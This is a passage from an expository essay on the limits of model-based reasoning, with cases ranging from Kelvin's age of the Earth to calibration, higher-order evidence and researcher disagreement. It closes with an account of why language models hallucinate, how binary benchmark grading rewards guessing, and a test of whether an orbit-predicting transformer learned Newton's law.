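The totals match the real ones, but B is now better for both kinds of small stone. The real data as given cannot rule this out, and a further division could reverse the result again.

A randomised trial offers some protection even against factors nobody has thought of. If a coin toss decides who gets which treatment, stone size, position and everything else about the patients beforehand can differ between the groups only by chance, and in a large trial these differences will usually be small. The doctor still needs to assume that her own patients respond like those in the trial.

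### Kelvin's age of the Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the age of the Earth in the early 1860s. He assumed that the planet had started out molten and solidified at a uniformly high temperature, and that its surface had stayed cool ever since. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) compares this to moving a roast turkey from the oven to a freezer. The outer centimetre cools in about 5 minutes, but the outer two centimetres take 20, because the time grows with the square of the depth. As the cool layer thickens, the temperature rises more gently with depth, so someone who measured the rise just under the skin could work out how long the turkey had been in the freezer.

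In Kelvin's calculation, the age t is

t = T² / (πκG²),

where T is the initial temperature above that of the surface, G is the rise in temperature per metre of depth, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. He took T to be 3,900 °C from experiments on melting rocks, and G to be 36 °C per kilometre from measurements underground. With κ at about 37 square metres a year, the formula gives roughly 100 million years. Because G is squared, halving it would quadruple the age. Allowing for the uncertainty in his measurements, Kelvin put the age between 24 million and 400 million years.

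Kelvin also had what looked like independent confirmation. The only plausible source of the Sun's energy at the time was the gravitational energy released as its matter came together, and he calculated that this could keep the Sun shining for no more than 100 million years. He later lowered his estimate of the Earth's age to about 20 million years.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's estimate was far too low because he assumed that the Earth was rigid throughout, so heat could move through the interior only by slow conduction. Better measurements would not have corrected the error, since repeating his calculation with the best modern values still gives between 24 million and 96 million years.

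John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, noticed this in 1894. After failing to persuade Kelvin in private, he published his objection in *Nature* the next year. If the material below a thin solid crust flows, it carries heat up from deep inside the planet, so the steep rise in temperature with depth just below the surface lasts much longer. Perry calculated that with a crust 50 kilometres thick and a perfectly mixed fluid underneath, the measurements were compatible with any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. Modern computer calculations of the flow confirm his reasoning.

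Kelvin had a good reason to think the Earth's interior was solid. Studies of the tides in the Earth itself had shown that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres of the mantle, the thick layer below the crust, were as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock might be rigid over hours and still flow over a thousand million years. He mentioned cobbler's wax because Kelvin liked to use it to demonstrate this behaviour. Kelvin would leave bullets on a layer of wax with corks underneath, and after a year the bullets had sunk to the bottom and the corks had risen to the top. He knew that a rigid material could flow slowly, but he never applied that idea to the Earth.

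Adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age hardly changes his answer, although the popular explanation for his mistake is that he did not know about radioactivity. Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found in 1903 that radioactive decay releases heat. The next year Ernest Rutherford, lecturing with Kelvin in the audience, tactfully said that Kelvin had limited the age of the Earth provided that no new source of heat was discovered. Radioactivity does supply about half of the heat now flowing out of the planet. But its sources are spread through a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick, and in 100 million years conduction can bring heat to the surface only from the outer 100 kilometres or so, which contain about 5% of the mantle. An undiscovered source of energy does explain Kelvin's error about the Sun, which runs on nuclear fusion. His estimates for the Earth and the Sun agreed,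 although they were wrong for different reasons.

Kelvin's original conclusion was reasonable in the 1860s. It became less reasonable once Perry showed which assumption it depended on, much as belief in Vulcan did after astronomers failed to find the planet.

### From the model to the world

These cases suggest a general argument:

1. Every finite model of a situation omits something.
2. Some possible omissions would reverse the model's conclusion.
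3. The reasoner cannot list all the omissions that would do so.
4. So the fact that a conclusion follows in the model does not by itself show that it is true.

Every model omits something, so pointing out that a particular model does is not much of a criticism. Kelvin's equation for a cooling solid leaves out almost everything about the ocean floor, but as American Scientist points out, it explains the depth of most of the floor. The equation fails near the volcanic ridges where the floor forms, and geophysicists have used the size of the error to estimate how much water circulates through the rock there. An omission also doesn't matter if it has no bearing on the question, so someone calculating the odds in a dice game can ignore the colour of the dice.

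Some omissions reverse conclusions, as the kidney stones and Perry's flowing mantle show, but others that could have done so do not. The conservationist's moth could have destroyed native plants but didn't, and the missing radioactive heat made almost no difference to Kelvin's result. A reasoner can sometimes rule out many omitted factors without identifying them, by calculating how large a factor would have to be to reverse the conclusion. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues considered the suggestion that some unknown trait, rather than smoking, causes lung cancer and also leads people to smoke. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so to explain the difference, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

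The history of science provides the best support for the claim that the reasoner cannot list the dangerous omissions. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists came to accept. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and produce the same features in the offspring. According to Stanford, it never occurred to Darwin that parent and child might be alike because both developed from the same inherited material. If such failures have been common, scientists today are probably also missing serious alternatives to their theories.

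Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. But Newton's law was successful and was still replaced, and many realists now claim only that the parts of a theory responsible for its success are likely to survive. Ludwig Fahrbach adds that most scientific work is recent, so failures from the nineteenth century are a poor guide to theories that have passed far more tests. Stanford has answered that peer review and dependence on large grants may make scientists less willing to explore unusual ideas.

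The realists are right that we need not expect every scientific belief to be overturned. It is hard to imagine any new theory on which blood does not circulate. But Stanford's argument does not depend on every belief being overturned, and a realist can accept that nobody has a complete list of alternatives. His argument is most persuasive for theories about things scientists can learn about only by eliminating rival explanations, because eliminating the known rivals does not rule out unknown ones.

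### Becoming aware of more

Unconceived theories are an extreme case of what Steele and Stefánsson call limited awareness. They define someone as unaware of a possibility if she would need further evidence or reflection to include it in her decision, whether because nobody has thought of it or she has forgotten it. They distinguish two ways awareness grows. A tenant wondering whether to buy a flat may have considered only whether her rent will rise. If she realises that her landlord might sell, she adds a new possibility to her list. If she realises that interest rates might change, she divides each existing possibility into finer ones.

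Bayes' theorem applies to possibilities that already have a credence, so it does not say what to do with a new one. The usual Bayesian advice, as Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, roughly state it, is to leave alone any credence that the learning does not directly affect. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed extending this to growing awareness with a rule called Reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that the reasoner already had in mind, the ratio of her credences in them should stay the same:

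P(A) / P(B) = P<sub>+</sub>(A) / P<sub>+</sub>(B),

where P<sub>+</sub> stands for her credences afterwards.

If this rule held in general, becoming aware of a new possibility could never change which of two old hypotheses was more probable. Steele and Stefánsson reject the rule with an example. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Someone then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He might go from thinking an affair 15 times as probable as a friendship to thinking the two about equally likely. This change breaks the rule but seems sensible, even though he has observed nothing new about his partner or his friend.

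A defender of the rule could say that he learned in two stages, first becoming aware of the party, which left the ratio unchanged, and then revising his credences. Steele and Stefánsson find the second stage hard to explain, since no new evidence prompts it. Chloé de Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) that orthodox Bayesianism can handle such cases if we treat growing awareness as drawing finer distinctions among possibilities the person already had. However we describe the change, his original confidence depended on his overlooking a possibility.

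People can still allow for possibilities they cannot describe. Steele and Stefánsson suggest expecting surprises in new or very complex situations, and where similar decisions have brought surprises before. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, which nobody has tried on the necessary scale. They add a column headed "??" to the decision table for outcomes that the policy-maker suspects but cannot specify. Suppose she values the known results of the plan at 10 on average, compared with 0 for doing nothing, and has a credence of 0.05 in "??". If she values the unknown outcomes at −190, the plan is worth the same as doing nothing, because 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 190 = 0. If she expects them to be worse than that, she should not go ahead, even though every outcome she can describe might favour the plan.

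The extra column can represent caution about the unknown, but the policy-maker has to supply its numbers herself. Steele and Stefánsson show how an observer could infer from her choices roughly how bad she expects the unknown outcomes to be, but the observer could not tell from those choices whether she is right.

To conclude that something is true because it follows from her model, a reasoner must also assume that the model omits nothing that would reverse the result. She can have good evidence for this assumption without listing everything the model omits. A randomised trial can provide some, as can a long record of success in similar cases or a calculation like Cornfield's of how strong an omitted factor would have to be to explain the result. She cannot get this evidence just by repeating her original calculation.

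### Why this is not relativism

Kelvin's calculation supports a conditional claim: if the Earth is a rigid, uniform body that has cooled by conduction from a molten start, then it is between 24 million and 400 million years old. Anyone can check that this age range follows from the condition, whatever they believe about geology. But the Earth does not meet the condition, and it did not meet it in the 1860s either. It was already 4.5 billion years old when Kelvin made his calculation, because its age does not depend on the model used to estimate it.

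Which kidney-stone figures to use also depends on the question, not on who is asking. An insurer that knows only that a patient in the study received treatment B should put the chance that it succeeded at 83%. A new patient choosing between the treatments should use the comparison that accounts for stone size. Both answers are correct for their own questions, and anyone who asks the same question about the same patients should get the same answer.

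Different beliefs can be reasonable for different reasoners. Ben was reasonable to trust his gauge, and the mechanic would not have been, although the amount of petrol in the tank was the same for both.

In 1867 Kelvin asked the geologist Andrew Ramsay whether the Earth's geological history could have lasted 10 billion years. Ramsay said yes, and added that neither of them could understand the other's reasons. Even if each man's answer was right by his own model, both were wrong about the Earth. It is more than ten times as old as Kelvin's upper limit for its age and less than half as old as the figure Ramsay was willing to accept.

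## How far a reasoner can check its own reliability

Anyone who knows how often careful people have been wrong should expect some of her own careful conclusions to be wrong too. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, showed that this expectation leads to a puzzle. Suppose an author writes in her preface that the book contains errors, because readers found mistakes in all her earlier books. She believes each statement in the new book, but she also believes that at least one of them is false. She knows these beliefs cannot all be true, yet each of them seems rational.

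Suppose the book makes 1,000 independent claims and she gives each a credence of 0.99. She should expect ten errors, and her credence that all the claims are true should be 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.00004. These credences are coherent. A conflict arises only if she treats a credence of 0.99 as belief and one of 0.00004 as disbelief. If the claims were instead either all true or all false, her credence that they were all true would be 0.99. She should still expect ten errors on average, because there would be a 1% chance that all 1,000 claims were false.

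Makinson tentatively answered that each belief is rational but the whole set is not, so the author must change something, though it is hard to see what. If she gives up the preface, she ignores what she learned from her earlier books. If she gives up the claims, she loses about 990 true beliefs to get rid of ten false ones, because she knows that some are wrong but not which. Keeping them all seems more sensible, and *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) counts the possibility of rational inconsistent belief among the lessons of the puzzle. Another lesson is that joining separately acceptable conclusions is unreliable. The author can be confident of any one of her claims, but once she joins 69 of them, her credence that all 69 are true falls below one half.

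### Calibration

The author could still check whether she makes errors about as often as she expects. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's weather before making her next forecast must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run.

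Choose some of the days by any rule that uses only information available the day before, such as "all days with a forecast close to 30%". Let p<sub>k</sub> be the proportion of the chosen days up to day k on which it rained, and let π<sub>k</sub> be her average forecast for those days. If the number of chosen days grows without limit, then

p<sub>k</sub> − π<sub>k</sub> → 0

with probability 1 according to her own prior. The reason is that she never expects today's forecast to be too high or too low, given what she knows when she makes it. She therefore expects her errors to cancel out.

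Belot objected to this kind of self-assurance, and it troubled Dawid as well. Suppose that each day the forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding. Coherence requires her to expect the results to behave like tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum exceeds her figure on 80 of the first 100 days, she has seen an outcome to which she gave a probability of less than one in a billion. She could sensibly conclude that she guesses too low and raise her figures. But her prior already specified how she would respond to every possible run of temperatures, so any further correction would make her incoherent.

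Dawid thought she should make the correction anyway. We use a statistical system for diagnosing patients only while it seems to work, and he thought a forecaster should treat her own prior the same way. He admitted that this might not improve her forecasts. Joseph Kadane, commenting on the paper, replied that nobody could write down such a prior, since it would have to cover every future discovery in meteorology. That makes the conflict less serious for a bounded reasoner, who has no complete plan to depart from. Kadane also asked what finite run of weather should persuade a forecaster that she is miscalibrated, and Dawid had no precise answer.

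Dawid had wondered whether a prior could correct itself well enough to be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. He used an example in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast, x. If x is 0.5 or less, the chance is x + 0.5, and if x is higher, the chance is 1 − x. A forecast of 0.3 therefore makes the chance 0.8, and a forecast of 0.7 makes it 0.3. The chance never equals the forecast, so no fixed forecasting method will be calibrated in such a world. Putnam's sequences defeat computable predictors in much the same way.

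Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can escape this trap by choosing her forecasts partly at random. The weather may depend on her method and her past forecasts, but not on the outcome of today's random draw. Suppose it has rained on more than 49% of the days she called 49%, and on fewer than 51% of the days she called 51%. She picks between these two forecasts at random for tomorrow, favouring the one with the smaller accumulated error. Rain would increase the first error or reduce the second, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right odds, neither outcome can increase the total error by much on average. By repeating this for whichever pair of neighbouring forecasts has such errors, she can get as close to calibration as she likes.

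She can do all this without knowing anything about the weather, so the result casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise, as Foster and Hart (2023) remark. They illustrate the problem with two forecasters in a place where rainy and dry days alternate, and the table adds a third. The first score measures how far each forecast is from the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster used it. The second measures how much the weather varied among days with the same forecast. Their sum is the Brier score. This version counts only the credence in rain, so its scores are half those of the version used for the rain forecasts earlier.

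| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration error | Variation within forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. The third forecaster is miscalibrated, since it always rains when she says 90%, but her forecasts are far more useful. Calibration is still worth checking, because a forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true only 60% of the time misleads people who rely on them.

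### Checking one faculty with another

To check her calibration, a forecaster has to know whether it rained. She finds out by looking, or by reading records that somebody else made by looking, so the check depends on eyesight and memory being reliable. She could try to test her eyesight the same way, by listing occasions when she seemed to see rain and it was in fact raining, but she would know it was raining only because she saw it.

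Suppose someone concludes that her eyesight is reliable from a record of its past successes, which she checked by looking. The philosopher William Alston called such arguments epistemically circular. Unlike in an ordinary circular argument, the conclusion is not among the premises, but she relies on it in accepting each premise. Alston examined the main attempts to show that sense perception is reliable without using perception, and concluded that none succeeds. He thought that an epistemically circular argument could still justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable. However, someone who trusts a crystal ball could use the ball to build up an equally impressive record for it, so the argument doesn't help a person who is unsure which of the two to trust.

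In 2000 Jonathan Vogel gave the example of a driver who looks at her fuel gauge, which reads full, and concludes both that the gauge reads full and that the tank is full. She notes that the gauge was right this time. After a month of this, she has a perfect record for the gauge but has never looked in the tank. Her method is clearly flawed, because she would have compiled the same record with a broken gauge.

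A dipstick would be a better check because it could give a different reading from the gauge. People can check their own faculties in the same way. Someone who sees a straight stick look bent in water can run her hand along it, and someone who remembers locking the door can go back and try the handle. Two sources with unrelated faults will seldom give the same false answer, but the person checking needs some reason to think the faults are unrelated. Vicki, whose experiences all come from one computer, would find that her sight and touch agreed perfectly. Unrelated mistakes can also produce agreement, as they did in Kelvin's estimates of the ages of the Earth and the Sun.

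Richard Foley concluded that nobody can get a guarantee of her own reliability without already relying on her faculties. He thought that inquiry has to begin with some trust in oneself, and that it is not irrational to proceed without the guarantee. This seems right, provided that the trust is open to correction. We can use our senses to find perceptual errors, as when we feel that a stick that looks bent in water is straight. A driver who checks her gauge only against its own readings has no way to find an error.

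### Evidence about one's own reasoning

A person can also get evidence that casts doubt on how well she has reasoned, which David Christensen and other philosophers call higher-order evidence. In an example that goes back to Adam Elga, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. She then realises that at her altitude she may be short of oxygen, which impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. If only 60% of pilots in this condition get such calculations right, Christensen's view implies that her credence in her answer should fall to roughly 0.6, even if she is unaffected and made no mistake.

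The pilot's altitude gives only her a reason to doubt the calculation. It is not evidence about how much fuel the plane burns, so a colleague on the ground who did the same calculation from the same figures could remain confident. A report that the fuel gauge is stuck, by contrast, would give anyone a reason to distrust the gauge. Christensen argues that to take her doubt seriously, the pilot has to set aside her original figures when she estimates her own reliability. Otherwise she could reason that the figures show she has enough fuel, that this was her answer, and that she must therefore be thinking clearly. This would be the mistake Vogel's driver makes with her gauge.

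Christensen thinks that if the pilot did the calculation properly, she cannot fully respect both her figures and the evidence about her own condition. The figures support a high credence, so lowering it gives them too little weight, but keeping it high ignores the evidence about her condition. The same conflict affects beliefs about logic and mathematics, since someone who has just proved a theorem may learn that she was in no state to judge proofs.

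Defenders of the "right reasons" view, such as Michael Titelbaum, deny that the pilot has to lower her credence. They hold that the figures alone determine what she should believe about the fuel, so she may keep her conclusion if she reasoned correctly. Titelbaum argues more generally that mistakes about what rationality requires are irrational, even when misleading evidence supports them. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio also doubts that higher-order evidence can defeat a good conclusion in the way Christensen supposes. People can always doubt whether they responded properly to their last doubt, and no rule for belief seems able to take account of all these doubts. Lasonen-Aarnio grants that a pilot who ignores the warning shows a bad disposition, but this criticizes the pilot's habits and leaves open whether the evidence supports her belief.

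One might try to combine the two views by letting the pilot stay confident that she has enough fuel while doubting that her evidence supports this. Sophie Horowitz objects that the pilot would then think "I have enough fuel, but my evidence probably doesn't support that". She would have to consider herself lucky to be right, without any reason to think she was lucky.

Suppose 60 of 100 pilots in the same position calculate correctly and 40 reach a false answer. If they all keep a credence of 0.99 in their answers, their average Brier score is about 0.78. If they all lower it to 0.6, the average improves to 0.48. The critics can fairly reply that the 60 who calculated correctly become less accurate, since their scores rise from almost 0 to 0.32. But a pilot cannot follow the advice to stay confident only if she reasoned well, because the 40 who got it wrong also think they reasoned well. Christensen's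 view therefore gives better guidance to a pilot deciding what to do, even if the critics are right about what the figures support.

### How well scientists judge their own errors

Physicists publish a measured value with a range that estimates how wrong it might be, and later measurements with better instruments can show whether the range was wide enough. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined past measurements and found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small. Only 2% of values should have fallen outside ranges given with 98% confidence, but 7% did among 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 estimates, the proportion ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

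The same problem appears outside older physics. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2017) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and other fields. If errors followed the usual bell curve, two measurements would disagree by five times the expected amount (5σ) less than once in a million comparisons. In some of the data, such disagreements were up to 100,000 times as common. Medical researchers estimated their uncertainties about as well as physicists did.

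Physicists can easily estimate random scatter by repeating a measurement, but repetition does not reveal a fault that affects every reading equally. Henrion and Fischhoff point out that physicists must use judgement to estimate how large such faults might be, and they found that the physicists' overconfidence was comparable to what psychologists find in other people.

In the social sciences, much of the uncertainty comes from choices about how to analyse the data. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The organisers promised authorship to every participant who finished, whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result. Seventy-one teams reported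 numerical results from 1,253 statistical models. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 16.9% were significantly positive, and most of the rest were not clearly different from zero.

The teams gave 89 conclusions, because some judged two measures of immigration separately. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and judged it untestable with these data in 12. If they were all answering one yes-or-no question, at least 23 of the 77 definite conclusions were wrong, whichever answer is correct. The organisers recorded 107 common features of the teams and their analyses, including statistical method and the researchers' expertise, but these left 95.2% of the variation in the estimates unexplained.

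Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argues that the teams disagreed less than it appears. They could combine several measures of immigration with six measures of support for social policy, so they were testing several hypotheses. Much of the variation was also within teams, and most estimates were close to zero. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, also argue that the effects were small. In *Reply to Mathur et al*, the organisers concede that they should have paid more attention to effect size. So the teams agreed fairly well that any effect was small, but a reader who saw only one team's conclusion would not have known how many others had reached a different one.

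It is also hard to find out why the teams differed, because research on how researchers go wrong depends on the same kinds of choices as the research it examines. The original study found no link between teams' results and their members' attitudes. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same experiment and concluded that pro-immigration teams tended to find more positive effects of immigration on support for social programmes, mostly because they chose different statistical models. But Auspurg and Brüderl argue in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* that this finding depends on a coding error that effectively left out 80 data points from four teams that contradicted it.

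In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and gave the data to at least five analysts per claim, which produced 504 new analyses. About 34% of the new estimates were very close to the original ones, but 74% of the analyses reached the same conclusion as the original study. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Every analyst agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. Agreement was more common for experiments than for observational studies, and analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no closer to the published results. The sample left out studies whose data were unavailable or whose results could not be reproduced by the original method, so the results may overstate how robust published research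 is.

For each team in the immigration study, the other teams' results were higher-order evidence. The teams could change their analyses after seeing those results, but none chose to, although some corrected coding mistakes the organisers had pointed out. A team might reasonably have kept the model it thought best, but on Christensen's view it should have become less confident in its conclusion, unless it had independent reason to think it was better at such analyses than the others.

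### What outsiders can learn from results

How a decision turned out can sway people's judgment of the reasoning behind it, an effect psychologists call outcome bias. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published five studies in which students evaluated other people's decisions about medical treatment or gambles for money. In one case, a surgeon recommends a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. Some students read that the operation succeeded and others that the patient died. Students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good, although they knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. They did this even though they said, when asked, that they should not take outcomes into account.

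The students were wrong to use the outcome because they could already see the surgeon's reasons. A surgeon who recommends this operation only when it is the right choice will still lose eight patients in every hundred. Outcomes can be useful to someone who cannot see how a decision was made, but a single outcome is weak evidence. If an adviser is equally likely to be right 70% of the time or 60% of the time, one correct answer raises the credence that she is the more reliable kind only from 0.5 to 0.54, by Bayes' theorem. Ten questions are not enough to tell the two kinds apart either, since a 60% reasoner will do at least as well as a 70% reasoner on about 40% of ten-question tests.

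An outsider needs about 140 questions to distinguish fairly dependably between reasoners who are right 70% of the time and those who are right 60% of the time. A test of that length can pass 80% of the more reliable group and only 5% of the less reliable one. Distinguishing 61% from 60% to the same standard takes almost 15,000 questions. These figures assume that the questions are independent and that each reasoner is equally reliable on all of them. A hundred forecasts that all depend on the same assumption about the economy may succeed or fail together, in which case they provide little more evidence than one.

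## What the errors of language models show

A language model can answer thousands of test questions in an afternoon, so its error rate is much easier to measure than a human adviser's. Researchers can also train small models to find out why they make particular mistakes.

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. In pretraining, developers adjust billions of numbers in the program until it assigns high probability to the text in a very large collection of documents. In post-training, they adjust the numbers again to make useful responses more probable, often by rewarding good responses. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have also built "reasoning models", which generate a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

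A language model has beliefs only in a limited sense. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to each option works like a credence, and researchers can check whether these probabilities are calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a chart in which OpenAI's GPT-4 is well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. A model reasons in the sense that it writes out intermediate steps. These steps usually make its answers more accurate, but they may not be how it reaches those answers. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned in 1976 that a researcher who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead himself about what it does. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* applies the same warning to the word "reasoning".

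### Falsehoods that come from pretraining

Mira could give each possible digit of pi a credence of 0.1 without naming a digit. A pretrained model that has to complete "her birthday is" may also spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, but it has to write something. It writes a date because a date usually comes next in the documents, and it is wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

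Plausible falsehoods of this kind are called hallucinations. To explain them, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, in which a program has to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They prove that

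error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. To find δ, take all the statements above the threshold and compare the total probability the model gives them with their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better simply by scaling those probabilities up or down.

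A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". A calibrated model that misclassifies 10% of such answers will therefore give a wrong date at least 19% of the time.

How well a model sorts true statements from false ones depends partly on how rare the facts are. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in many documents. Alan Turing found that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. Kalai and colleagues use this idea to show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is lower because it subtracts some corrections. For a perfectly calibrated model, it is about 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8%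 with one million.

Missing evidence is only one cause of error. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the two before it. If the next word should be "her" after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "his" after "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model cannot get both right, since both end in "out of". If the two are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time however much text it is trained on, because, as with the coin tosser, the truth is not among its hypotheses. DeepSeek-V3, which receives text in chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters, had similar difficulty counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". There is one, but in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and counted correctly.

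*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no notion of truth beyond the training documents. In that version, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that is not in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 version does distinguish valid statements from errors, but it classifies a response based on the prompt alone. If someone asks about phones but means landlines, the theory cannot count an answer that is correct for mobiles as an error.

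The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would imitate the training text poorly, and pretraining optimizes for imitating that text.

### Why models guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even guessing a stranger's birthday scores better on average than answering "I don't know". Guessing is therefore rational on such a test, although it would be irrational to feel sure of the date. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong,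 with no credit for admitting uncertainty.

They recommend stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A guess then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. An error costs 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. At 0.75 it costs 3, though the paper mistakenly gives 2.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The table adds two models from late 2026. They took a different test, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, so their results are harder to compare with those of the first two. The breakdowns for the added models are calculated from the rounded figures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

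| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

o4-mini scored higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on the usual measure, the percentage of right answers, but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. This fits the theory that grading rewards guessing, but it does not show that grading caused the difference, since the models also differ in other ways. Reasoning does not explain the difference. OpenAI's first reasoning models declined more questions than its ordinary models in *Introducing SimpleQA*, but o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined hardly any.

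Models have improved considerably since then. In November 2025, the best scores on AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, were only slightly above zero. By spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33, and by September it listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 44. The October version left out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, but Gemini 4 Carbon still reached 54.

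Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly in October, but it gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on about two-thirds of the questions it did not get right, compared with 11% for Carbon. If each wrong answer lost 9 points instead of 1, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable about −130, although models might decline more often if their instructions stated the larger penalty.

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, including refusals. A low rate can come from ignorance, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. OpenAI observes that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, but one that knows a little has to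 judge which questions it can answer.

Developers' own figures need particular care. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but the company changed the figure later that day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), a spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and set-up. That variation is about as large as the rate itself.

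### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also be right nearly every time without having learned the law behind what it predicts. Kepler could calculate where the planets would be before Newton explained why they moved that way. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each next position of the planets from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

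They then gave the network a new task that should be easy for anything that uses Newton's law. The law makes the force between a planet and its sun

F = G m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r²,

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further to predict this force, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. Its predictions for the rest were poor.

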